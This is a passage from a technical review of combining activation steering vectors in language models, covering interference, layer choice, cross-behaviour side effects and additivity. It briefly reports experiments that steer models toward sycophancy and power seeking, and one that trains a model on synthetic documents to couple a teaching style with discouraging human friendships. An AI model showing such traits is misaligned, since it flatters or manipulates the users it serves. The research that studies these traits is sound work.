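One possible reason is that the combined shift is too strong. Two orthogonal vectors of equal length, each with a coefficient of 2.5, produce a total shift 2.5×√2 = 3.5 times as long as either vector. If the vectors instead have a cosine similarity of 0.24, the shift along each one is 2.5×1.24 = 3.1 times its length. Both figures are beyond the range that Zeng and colleagues tested with single traits. Bas and Novak found that behaviours tend to weaken past a certain strength, so two vectors could each work at 2.5 alone and still fail together.

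When Ghasemi and colleagues added pairs of trait vectors to Qwen-2.5-7B with a coefficient of 1 and no calibration, coherence fell from 93.2 to 28.5. The average trait score also fell, from 1.72 to 1.16, which is lower than with no steering. Someone who saw only the trait scores might conclude that the traits had suppressed each other, but the text had become incoherent. Zeng and colleagues classify pairs by trait scores alone, so their categories cannot distinguish suppression from incoherence. They also compare each pair with the traits' best single scores, and a coefficient of 2.5 at layer 20 may not be the best setting for every trait.

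If the vectors are all about equally long, steering strength cannot fully explain why some pairs were destructive. Every pair had the same coefficients, yet 131 of the 171 pairs were not destructive. Raising the cosine from 0.13 to 0.24 lengthens the sum of two unit vectors by only 5%. But Zeng and colleagues used raw vectors, so the destructive pairs may have contained longer ones. Some traits may also tolerate less steering than others.

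The study used one model, one layer and one strength, and it had no random vectors of equal length for comparison, a limitation that Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) provide some evidence in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that extra length can be harmless. They added a random orthogonal unit vector to the vector for each of five traits. This changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 on Qwen2.5-3B, and the scores stayed similar at coefficients up to 3. The test is meaningful for Llama because Kang and colleagues steered the same model with pushes of similar size. Their Qwen models needed pushes about ten times as large, so the random push on Qwen was probably too small to reveal much.

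Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran the missing control at much higher steering strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each with its own direction. They chose three nearly orthogonal features in Qwen3-1.7B, related to philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder. When they subtracted any one of them with a coefficient of 500, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they subtracted all three at that strength, the instructions filled with placeholder words.

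The sum of the three unit vectors had length 1.91, so the total push was about 955. For comparison, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted random directions with a coefficient of 1,000. Their detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 replies with the three features, but in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the direction of the sum mattered as well as its length. A large push was damaging even in a random direction, reducing the variety of the vocabulary by about a third. These interventions were extreme. The model's activations had an average length of 1,577 over the prompt and about 840 over the reply, so ρ was around 0.6 on the prompt and above 1 on the reply.

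Both length and direction could have contributed to the 40 destructive pairs. If the 171 combinations were repeated with each vector at a coefficient of about 1.8, two orthogonal vectors of equal length would produce the same total shift as one vector at 2.5. If most of the 40 pairs were then no longer destructive, excessive strength would be the likely cause. If they still failed while single vectors at 3.5 worked, the cause would be the combination itself.

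## One layer or several layers

When steering vectors interfere at one layer, an operator can try injecting each of them at a different layer. The idea comes from a 2024 experiment on Llama 2, and later groups adopted it partly because merging the vectors had failed in that experiment. It is unclear whether the separation itself helps, because moving a vector to another layer also changes how well the layer suits it, and the published comparisons often change the vectors' strength as well.

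### What changes when the layers differ

Suppose v₁ enters the residual stream at one layer and v₂ enters at a later one. Let F(h) be everything that the layers in between add to the stream when they start from h. Without steering, the stream at the later layer is h + F(h). With both vectors, it is

h + a₁·v₁ + F(h + a₁·v₁) + a₂·v₂

The total shift is the difference between the two:

a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂ + [F(h + a₁·v₁) − F(h)]

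The first two terms are the same sum as in single-layer steering, so opposing vectors can still cancel. The bracket is the response of the intervening layers to the first vector. (The formula leaves out earlier tokens, which those layers also use.)

If the two layers are neighbours, the bracket reflects very little processing. It could become large when the layers are further apart, but measurements of how an added vector changes across layers disagree. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors at single layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its mathematical reasoning. One layer after the injection, the shift was nearly the same for every token, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average shift. The shift drifted in later layers, but the cosine stayed above 0.3. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the shift in the injected direction decayed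 exponentially and the whole stream moved back towards its unsteered state. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), the angle between the steered and unsteered streams instead grew from about 12° at the steering layer to over 40° at the last layer.

The simple sum is therefore probably accurate for neighbouring layers and less accurate for distant ones. If the injected direction does fade, placing the vectors further apart could reduce cancellation, because less of the first vector would remain when the second is added. The first vector's direct effect would also be weaker by then, though the intervening layers may already have turned it into something useful.

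A vector injected early also passes through more layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues found that a vector trained at the last layer, with no later layers to process it, mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt instead recovered about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy. Vectors at earlier layers worked differently.

A change at one layer may also be too small to have much effect. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, replaced the activation at one layer with the activation the model produces when it performs the desired task. In both cases they tested, this had less than 2% of the effect of doing so at all the remaining layers. Steering at one layer did work, but with vectors 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in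 Llama. Steering at several layers might allow smaller vectors, but the experiment replaced whole activations and didn't test this.

The extraction layer matters as well. Sinii and colleagues found that when the shift from an early layer's vector reached a later layer, it was nearly orthogonal to the vector they had trained there, so an early vector doesn't simply turn into the later layer's vector. They studied trained vectors, however, and mean-difference vectors for the same attribute may be more alike across layers.

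Finally, the later vector is added to activations that the earlier one has already changed. Both vectors normally come from the unsteered model, so the second might no longer fit. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *TopoSteer* by steering one behaviour at two or three layers. In one version, they extracted all the vectors from the unsteered model. In the other, they injected the first vector before choosing the next layer and extracting its vector, and repeated this if they used a third.

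They compared the versions on five models, with four rules for choosing layers besides random choice. In 32 of the 40 comparisons, the average probability of the intended answer differed by less than one percentage point. In six of the other eight, extracting the vectors again gave the lower probability. Using vectors from the unsteered model therefore seems to work about as well as extracting them again, at least when they all serve one behaviour. The two versions could also choose different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extraction.

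### Five behaviours on Llama 2

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) started the discussion with an experiment in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on two-choice questions about five behaviours: myopia, wealth seeking, political sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Myopia here means preferring an immediate reward, such as an 8% chance of $100 today over a 12% chance of $200 in a month. They scored each behaviour by the share of answers that matched it.

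They first merged all five vectors at a single layer in eight ways. They summed or averaged the vectors, gave each a coefficient of 1 or the coefficient that had worked best for it alone, and added or subtracted the result. They then injected the original vectors at layers 11 to 15, with one shared coefficient.

Van der Weij and colleagues expected the vectors at different layers to interact, since each would enter a stream that the others had changed. They nevertheless found this approach more promising than merging. The results differed considerably by behaviour:

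| Behaviour | Merged at layer 15 | Own layer | Result with separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Some substantial effects, but one merge raised it even when subtracted | 11 | Similar to steering it alone |
| Wealth seeking | No substantial effect | 12 | Similar to steering it alone |
| Sycophancy | No substantial intended effect | 13 | No effect, as when steered alone |
| Agreeableness | No substantial intended effect | 14 | Small and unreliable, and reversed at small coefficients |
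| Opposition to immigration | Generally the opposite of the intended effect | 15 | Weaker than alone, and only at small coefficients |

Using separate layers thus worked well for two of the five behaviours. General ability declined only slightly, with the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly in ordinary text and code falling by a couple of percentage points at coefficients of 1 and −1.

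The researchers did not tune the two approaches equally, though. For separate layers, they tried 81 shared coefficients, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05, but they tested each merged vector at only one strength. A merged vector that failed at that strength might have worked at another.

Some of the merges also had unfavourable strengths. Averaging five vectors with coefficients of 1 gives each a coefficient of 0.2, while the best individual coefficients at layer 15 ranged from 0.5 to 5 in size. For subtraction, the weighted merges gave sycophancy a coefficient of 5 and opposition to immigration a coefficient of 0.5. Unless the sycophancy vector was much shorter than the others, it would have dominated the sum, even though it had a negligible effect alone.

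The fairest comparison is between the unweighted sum and separate layers with a shared coefficient of 1, because each vector has the same coefficient in both. The unweighted sum generally had smaller effects than the individual vectors, which is some evidence for using separate layers. But four of the five vectors also came from different layers in the two conditions. Testing the unweighted sum at several strengths would have shown whether the vectors needed separate layers or the sum just needed a different strength.

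### A layer for each attribute

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, steered Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to follow two instructions at once by adding the vectors at separate layers. Each vector went into the layer where it had worked best alone. They cited van der Weij and colleagues' failed merges as their reason for not combining the vectors. One experiment paired a length instruction with format instructions, such as writing in lowercase or highlighting parts of the text. Another paired lowercase with avoiding a given word. Steering improved compliance with both instructions in each experiment.

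The distances between layers were larger than in the Llama 2 experiment. The length vector entered at layer 12, while most of the format vectors that Phi-3 used when the prompt contained no written instruction entered between layers 18 and 28. For each format vector, the researchers also adjusted the coefficient to the current activation:

c = z̄ − h·u

Here u is the unit vector for the instruction, h·u is the activation's current component in that direction, and z̄ is the average component on prompts that contain the instruction. c is smaller if the length vector has already moved the stream in the format direction, and larger if it has moved the stream the other way. This may correct some interference automatically. Stolfo and colleagues didn't test both vectors at one layer for comparison, so their success could come from using separate layers, this adjustment, or choosing attributes that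 combine easily.

Kang and colleagues tested the approach more widely, on four models. They first steered each attribute alone at four layers and five strengths, with 70 prompts per setting. Language worked best at or near the earliest of the four layers, and conciseness generally at the second. At the latest layer, language steering scored close to zero on every model, whatever the coefficient. They then used the following settings for the combinations:

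| Model | Language: layer | Language: coefficient | Conciseness: layer | Conciseness: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16 | 4 | 36 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 40 | 22 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12 | 80 | 28 | 80 |

Even at suitable layers, steering language and conciseness together did not match prompting. Llama-3.1-8B did worst and Qwen2.5-14B did best, and results varied widely between languages. With a refusal-related attribute as a third target, steering beat prompting on average.

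Excessive strength doesn't easily explain the ranking of the models. If the stream carried both vectors forward unchanged and they were orthogonal, the total push would be √(4² + 6²) = 7.2 on Llama-3.1-8B and 72 on Qwen2.5-14B. Both totals are below the largest single pushes tested on those models, 8 and 80, yet one model had the weakest results and the other the strongest.

Kang and colleagues attribute the pair's unreliability to a slight overlap between its vectors at late layers, since the vectors are nearly orthogonal elsewhere. But they tested the combination only at the layers in the table, where the vectors overlapped less. They also computed cosines between vectors from the same layer, but steered the model with a language vector from one layer and a conciseness vector from another. The relevant overlap is between the conciseness vector and what remains of the language vector at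 the layer where the conciseness vector is added. The late overlap was also larger for languages that the model splits into more tokens, so it may partly reflect text length.

Kang and colleagues didn't test the language and conciseness vectors together at the same layer either. Near-orthogonal vectors should interfere little geometrically even at one layer, so this pair might have worked equally well there. Their results show that each attribute needs a suitable layer and strength, but not that the two layers must differ.

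### Separation or better tuning

Two later studies compare shared and separate layers directly. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) tested sets of three and four undesirable traits, including power seeking and sycophancy, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. It used both mean-difference vectors and trained vectors, which gave 28 comparisons, and measured how steeply a judge's trait score rose with the coefficient. One vector per layer beat an averaged vector at a single layer in 17 of the 28, with 11 wins out of 14 on Llama but 6 out of 14 on Mistral.

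Averaging weakened each vector to a third or a quarter of its strength, so one would expect a flatter rise even without interference. But poor layer choices may have hurt the separate vectors on Mistral. In three of the four Mistral configurations, the selection procedure placed most of the vectors at layers 0 to 2, and the separate vectors did better in only 3 of the 11 comparisons. In the fourth, it placed them at layers 10, 11 and 13, and they did better in all three comparisons. Early layers did no such obvious harm on Llama.

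Wicaksana and colleagues' own method, SYNC, chooses a layer for each trait at every generated token. It had the highest score in 21 of the 28 comparisons. But it also adds the averaged vector at every layer while the model processes the prompt, and this step accounted for most of the gain when the researchers tested the parts separately. Changing layers during generation produced a significant further gain in steerability in only one of the four combinations of model and extraction method. Because much of SYNC's advantage comes from a merged vector, its results are little evidence that vectors must be kept separate.

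The closest thing to a same-layer control comes from Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards pairs of writing styles. For each style alone, they chose between layers 16 and 20 and tuned the coefficient. When both styles in a pair preferred the same layer, they could sum the vectors there after removing their overlap, average them there, or move one of them to an adjacent layer. They also tried averaging unit vectors at a fixed layer with a separate coefficient. A judge scored style and coherence from 0 to 100:

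| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum without overlap | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Average with tuned coefficients | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of unit vectors at layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Applying the vectors at different layers instead of summing them raised the style score by 3.1 points on Qwen and lowered it by 3.5 on Llama. The standard errors were between 3 and 4 points, so neither difference is convincing. Coherence also moved in opposite directions on the two models. On Qwen, averaging unit vectors at layer 20 scored better on both style and coherence than using different layers.

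Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering two styles at separate layers may amplify both and so damage the text. The damage could instead come from the strength of the steering. The unit-vector method added a vector for each style as long as the average steering vector at that layer, roughly equivalent to a coefficient of 1, while the search for individual settings tried coefficients from 1 to about 5. The unit-vector method may therefore have produced more coherent text only because its steering was weaker.

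This control has other weaknesses. If two styles had different preferred layers, the first three methods in the table became identical, which would hide some of the difference between them. The drops that Subbiah and colleagues report also imply that the single-style baseline differed slightly between methods, so the methods may not have been tested on exactly the same pairs. Results from moving a vector by one layer are weak evidence about a distance of eight layers, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B.

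Choosing the right layer, by contrast, can help a great deal. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-3B towards conscientiousness, the probability of the intended answer was 51.6% with vectors at layers 21 to 23 and 84.9% at layers 33 to 35. They steered only one behaviour, so interference between attributes played no part. If two attributes are best steered at different layers, using a separate layer for each will often improve the result simply because each vector works better there.

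A test of interference would therefore measure how much each vector's effect weakens when the other is added, with layers and coefficients held fixed. In an invented example, a German vector alone produces German in 80% of replies at layer 6 and 50% at layer 14. Adding a brevity vector at layer 14 lowers these figures to 70% and 40%. Using separate layers produces far more German, but the drop is 10 points in both cases, so separation has not reduced interference. A smaller drop with the German vector at layer 6 would have shown reduced interference.

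None of these studies reports that comparison across widely spaced layers. Their results justify choosing a layer for each attribute, but if the attributes all work well at the same layer, there is little evidence that steering them at different layers would help.

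## Behaviours that move together

A steering vector rarely changes only the intended attribute, whichever layer it is added to. Steering towards initiative, for example, can also produce more examples, longer explanations and less punchy prose. Behaviours that systematically move together are entangled, and a combination of vectors has the side effects of each one. If a German vector also lengthens replies, a brevity vector has to offset the extra length even when the two vectors are perpendicular.

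A side effect can come from the contrast examples, the training text, the model's later layers or the judge. Distinguishing these causes is useful because fixing one may not fix the others.

### Flawed examples and learned associations

A mean-difference vector contains everything that differs, on average, between the two groups of examples. If they differ in two features with directions d₁ and d₂, the vector is approximately

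v = Δz₁·d₁ + Δz₂·d₂

where each Δz is the difference between the groups in the average amount of that feature. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) has a simple example from image generation. If the prompts for an age vector pair a young woman with an old man, the vector changes gender as well as age. Pairing young and old people of the same gender brings Δz₂ to zero.

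The flaw can be harder to spot in language models. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked a small Llama model whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model always answered that the statement followed. They made a vector from the difference between successful and failed answers, but those answers also differed in the label the model gave. When they added the vector only on contradiction questions, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%, which looked like better reasoning. On questions the model had already handled well, the same vector cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now reported contradictions that weren't there.

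Better examples cannot remove an association that the model has learned. For instance, toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that some entanglement between toxicity and negative sentiment may be inherent.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Behavioral Couplings* that training text can link two behaviours, so that steering a model towards one also produces the other. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 generated documents about a fictional character with two behaviours, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. When they steered the model towards the rubber-duck style alone, it also discouraged friendships in 70% of replies at the best settings. For two other characters, the second behaviour reached 60% and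 90%. The second behaviour never appeared when they steered a model that had not been trained on the documents.

Removing the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector did not prevent this, as the maximum rates were still 60% to 80%. Overlap between the two vectors therefore cannot fully explain the effect. Prompting alone for the first behaviour also produced the second in 45% to 56% of replies, so the association isn't limited to steering.

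These rates show what is possible more than what is typical. The second behaviour emerged only at some layers and coefficients, and the documents presented the link between the behaviours as established fact, more firmly than ordinary text usually links two attributes.

### Later layers and judges

Even when the examples are clean and the attributes are unrelated, a vector may change several behaviours if later layers use the same intermediate result for all of them. For example, if a vector leads the model to plan a longer answer, that answer also has more room for examples, caveats and background. The change can then spread further during the reply, because each new word depends on the words already written. It is difficult to isolate shared computation as the cause, since one would have to find that computation and show that the steering vector acts through it.

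A side effect can also exist only in the judge's scores. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a halo effect, in which a judge model given several criteria tends to score them all similarly. GPT-4o-Mini's caution rating for the sustainable-living reply changed when the request also included other tones. This is an example of rubric interference, the subject of *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026).

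Asking about each attribute in a separate call helps. When language models graded student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), this halved the halo effect. The study found no credible evidence that the models' halo effect was worse than that of trained human raters, so replacing the model judge with people might not solve the problem.

### Measuring 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues made the broadest measurement of side effects, using Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They arranged the results in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each behaviour they measured. They built it as follows:

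1. For each behaviour, they made a mean-difference vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They scaled the vector to unit length and injected it at one middle layer.
2. They kept the vector only if it reliably changed its own behaviour. This left 52 vectors on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen, but they still measured all 67 behaviours.
3. The steered model answered 96 prompts, from ambiguous requests to emotional messages, at five coefficients and with four replies at each.
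4. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every reply from 1 to 4 on each behaviour, with a separate request for each rating.
5. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the ratings as the coefficient increased. The average slope over all prompts is M_ij, the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j.

This took about 128,000 replies per model. Ong and colleagues tested whether each entry in the matrix differed from zero, correcting for the thousands of tests. They also rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, and the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. Random vectors had almost no effect.

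Steering one behaviour often changed others. These side effects were significant for 33% of the tested pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen, so each vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected nine. The largest effect on that model was a 1.09-point rise in initiative, caused by a vector for explaining policies clearly. Only 7% to 23% of the significant effects exceeded half a point.

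### Elaboration against terseness

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. Initiative, giving examples and building up the background a learner needs were at one end, and punchiness and minimal answers were at the other. Many vectors with quite different purposes therefore had the side effect of making replies either more elaborate or more terse.

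Ong and colleagues' checks make it unlikely that the judge produced this pattern by rewarding length or by treating these behaviours as one. In ratings of unsteered replies, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance. A model of side effects based only on reply length explained at most 19% of the variance in the matrix, and the pattern persisted after they removed the judge's usual response to length from the scores.

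These checks don't rule out the contrast examples as a cause. A prompt that asks for initiative or worked examples probably leads to a fuller answer than its opposite, so many of the 67 vectors may share a component that makes answers more elaborate. Remaking the vectors from pairs that call for equally long answers would test this.

Whatever the cause, reply length is a warning sign that is easy to measure. How much a vector lengthened replies had a correlation of 0.93 or 0.94 with its position in the pattern. Before combining a brevity vector with another vector, an operator can check whether the other one makes replies longer.

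Checking only length won't reveal every side effect, since 43% to 50% of the significant ones lay mostly outside the pattern. An operator could miss some of the more serious ones, because effects on safety behaviours were largely separate from the pattern on the Gemma models, though not on Qwen.

### Opposite effects in the two directions

Steering towards thoroughness made Gemma-3-4B disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough reply has room for caveats, while a reply that dwells on what is unknown covers less of the topic. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign, depending on the model. A stricter test of both effects together confirmed all 39 such pairs on Gemma-3-4B and 46 of the 53 on Qwen. Gemma-3-12B had 95 such pairs, and the test confirmed 89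 of the 90 with enough data.

Cosine similarity cannot predict both effects when steering with v_i changes behaviour j differently from how steering with v_j changes behaviour i. Because cos(v_i, v_j) = cos(v_j, v_i), any forecast based only on the cosine must give both effects the same value. If the true effects are +0.4 and −0.4, a forecast of +0.4 is right for the first and wrong by 0.8 for the second. The forecast with the smallest squared error is zero, which misses both effects by 0.4 each.

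Ong and colleagues tested how well raw cosine similarity predicted side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. It explained only 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance on the three models. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but they identified it only after seeing the results.

Asymmetry is only part of the reason cosine predicts side effects poorly. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which is the same in both directions, and a part that changes sign when the direction is reversed. By Ong and colleagues' figures, the symmetric part accounts for roughly 60% of the matrix's squared size, including each vector's effect on its own behaviour, so a better symmetric measure could have predicted the effects much better than cosine did. The angle between two steering vectors appears to be a poor guide even to side effects that are similar in both directions.

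### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

To allow for asymmetry, a forecast can represent the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour with different vectors. Ong and colleagues keep the steering vector v_i for the behaviour they steer. For the behaviour that might change, they train a linear probe r_j, which estimates the judge's rating from the activations four or five layers after the injection. They also fit a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the ones at the injection layer. The forecast is

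M_ij ≈ (W·v_i)·r_j

Multiplying by W estimates the push a few layers later, and the dot product measures how far that push moves the probe's estimate of behaviour j. The forecast gives the sign and relative size of each effect, but not a calibrated change in the rating.

The two side effects can have opposite signs, as in this two-dimensional example. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, the steering vectors are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), and the probes are r₁ = (1, −0.5) and r₂ = (0.5, 1). Steering behaviour 1 changes behaviour 2 by v₁·r₂ = 0.5, while steering behaviour 2 changes behaviour 1 by v₂·r₁ = −0.5. The cosine between the steering vectors is zero, so from the cosine alone we would expect no side effect in either direction.

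Ong and colleagues fitted W and the probes on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model, so the forecaster needs no steered text. They tested it on 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably. The table compares its forecasts with those from raw cosine, for steering vectors whose side effects were held out. The signs in the table cover the tenth of side effects that each method predicted to be largest.

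| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with measured effects, forecaster | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Rank correlation with measured effects, raw cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Highest correlation that measurement noise allows | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Correct signs, forecaster | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Correct signs, raw cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |

The forecaster ranks side effects better than cosine does, though far less accurately than the noise would allow. It predicts their signs correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its lead over cosine on signs is small enough to be due to chance. Cosine is symmetric, so it predicts the same sign for both directions of a pair, but it can still do well because the two effects in most pairs do not have opposite signs.

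The forecaster also misses most of the large effects. The tenth of side effects that it flags as largest includes only 18% to 23% of those that actually are. The size of a side effect depends more on the behaviour affected, which explains 34% to 49% of the variance in size, than on the choice of steering vector, which explains 5% to 15%. Knowing which behaviours other vectors tend to move is therefore a better guide to large effects, but learning this requires steering the model.

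Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced W·v_i with the shift they measured while steering, the rank correlation rose to 0.447 on Gemma-3-12B but fell slightly on the other two models. A probe trained on ordinary text may read steered activations poorly.

### Safety benchmarks and summaries

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, asked which safety-related behaviours are most easily disturbed. They used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on refusal, hallucination or bias, then measured the rest of a benchmark with 18 datasets. Their entanglement score is

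E = √((1/n)·Σ(steered score − unsteered score)²)

where the sum covers the n datasets outside the area they steered. Improvements and declines both raise E. If one of 16 datasets moves by 20 points and the others don't move at all, E is 5 points, so a modest score can hide a large change.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations, shifted most, along with moral and political judgements. Their scores exceeded 10% on Llama and were about 5% on the other models, while reasoning stayed below 2%. The scoring method could explain part of this difference, since GPT-4o judged the social behaviours and the reasoning questions had fixed answers. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the moral questions also had fixed answers and their scores still moved.

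The direction of a side effect could also depend on the model and on how the vector was extracted. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left by up to 28% on Gemma and to the right by up to 25% on Llama. On Llama, Siu and colleagues used vectors extracted in two different ways to reduce invented facts. One also made the model contradict a supplied text less often, while the other made it do so more often. An operator therefore needs to measure the side effects of the particular vectors and model in use. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause, but only as a hypothesis.

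Steering summaries produces much less entanglement. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries on 13 models. Apart from one pair, steering one property left the others roughly unchanged until the vectors were strong enough to damage the text. Testing four properties gives far fewer chances to find a side effect than testing 67 behaviours. The prompts also requested summaries of one, three or ten sentences, which probably left little room for the elaboration pattern that dominated Ong and colleagues' matrix.

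The exception was that steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering sentiment did not noticeably change toxicity. Braun and colleagues explain that negative text need not be toxic. Toxicity may also have been hard to change in either direction, because the unsteered summaries contained almost none and even the toxicity vector added little until its coefficient reached about 2, when the text was already deteriorating.

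Prompting for toxic summaries also lowered the sentiment score, because the sentiment classifiers rate toxic text as negative. This side effect can therefore occur without any flaw in the steering vector, and a cleaner toxicity vector would probably still have it.

### From one vector to two

None of these experiments applied vectors for two different behaviours together, but a cross-effect matrix does give a first estimate. If effects add up, applying vectors 1 and 2 with coefficients a₁ and a₂ changes behaviour j by

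a₁·M₁ⱼ + a₂·M₂ⱼ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure vectors each raise their own behaviour by 0.6, that thoroughness steering also raises disclosure by 0.3, and that disclosure steering lowers thoroughness by 0.3. Applying both vectors should then raise disclosure by 0.9 but thoroughness by only 0.3. The smaller gain in thoroughness would be a cross-effect of the disclosure vector, not interference, because the thoroughness vector would still contribute its full 0.6.

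Interference would appear as a departure from the sum of the vectors' separate effects, so measuring one vector at a time cannot reveal it. The forecaster cannot predict it either, because it is linear and its forecast for two vectors is always the sum of its forecasts for each.

The estimate is also less reliable at high strengths. Adding two vectors, each at a coefficient chosen for use alone, may push the model beyond the range that Ong and colleagues tested. Even within that range, a straight line failed to fit 12% to 23% of the significant effects on individual prompts, compared with 5% expected by chance, although the curvature was small. A rating already near 4 also has little room to rise, even if the sum predicts a larger increase.

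Each vector in the matrix also acted alone on the model, and a second vector may fit less well once the first has shifted the activations. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) attributes failures in steering several traits to this mismatch, but the mismatch seemed to matter little when Nguyen and colleagues steered a single behaviour.

The type of prompt may also matter. Each entry in the matrix is an average over six kinds of request. When Ong and colleagues compared two halves of the Gemma-3-4B data, the differences between these kinds correlated at only 0.28. A vector's average effect may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on coding questions alone.

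The matrix is still useful for deciding what to test. Measuring 52 vectors one at a time takes 52 experiments, while testing every pair, as Zeng and colleagues did with 19 traits, would take 1,326. An operator considering a particular pair can look for behaviours that both vectors affect strongly. The combination may overshoot if the effects have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, a small error in either estimate could reverse the predicted result, so those behaviours need to be measured with both vectors on.

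## Whether behaviours combine linearly

Adding up two vectors' separate effects correctly predicts their combined effect only if behaviours combine linearly, which can mean three different things. If directions are additive, the direction extracted from examples with both attributes is the sum of the directions extracted for each attribute separately. If responses are additive, two small pushes together change the model's output by the sum of the changes each causes alone. If scores are additive, changes in a judge's ratings of the finished text add up in the same way.

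Directions, responses and scores can each add up when one of the others doesn't. For example, the warmth and brevity vectors may sum exactly to the vector for warm, brief replies, but the responses won't add up if a unit in a later layer switches on only when both vectors are present. Responses can also add up when directions don't. If examples of polite criticism contain euphemisms, which neither plain politeness nor plain criticism needs, the joint direction has a part that both single directions lack. Small amounts of the two single vectors could still make polite wording and critical wording more likely by the expected amounts. Scores can add up even though responses don't if the second vector strengthens the first vector's effect on half the prompts and weakens it equally on the rest, because the changes cancel out in the average. Scores can also fail to add up when responses do, because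 a rating has a maximum.

### The interaction term

Let f be any number computed from the residual stream h, such as how strongly the model prefers a German word to an English one. For unit vectors u and v with coefficients a and b, the interaction is

I = f(h + a·u + b·v) − f(h + a·u) − f(h + b·v) + f(h)

I is the amount by which adding v changes the effect of u, so it is zero if the effects add up. If f measures u's own attribute, a nonzero I is interference.

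For a small push d, f is approximately

f(h + d) ≈ f(h) + g·d + ½·dᵀHd

where g holds the slopes of f and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change as h moves. Putting in d = a·u + b·v gives

f(h) + a(g·u) + b(g·v) + ½a²·uᵀHu + ½b²·vᵀHv + ab·uᵀHv

The two single pushes account for every term except the last, so the subtraction leaves

I ≈ ab·uᵀHv

Halving both steering coefficients halves each vector's linear effect but quarters the interaction between them. Almost any smooth network will therefore look additive if the coefficients are small enough, so a test of additivity is informative only at strengths that visibly change the text. Some methods for adding weight changes avoid this interaction by fine-tuning a linearised copy of the model, but a steering vector has to pass through the model's original nonlinear layers.

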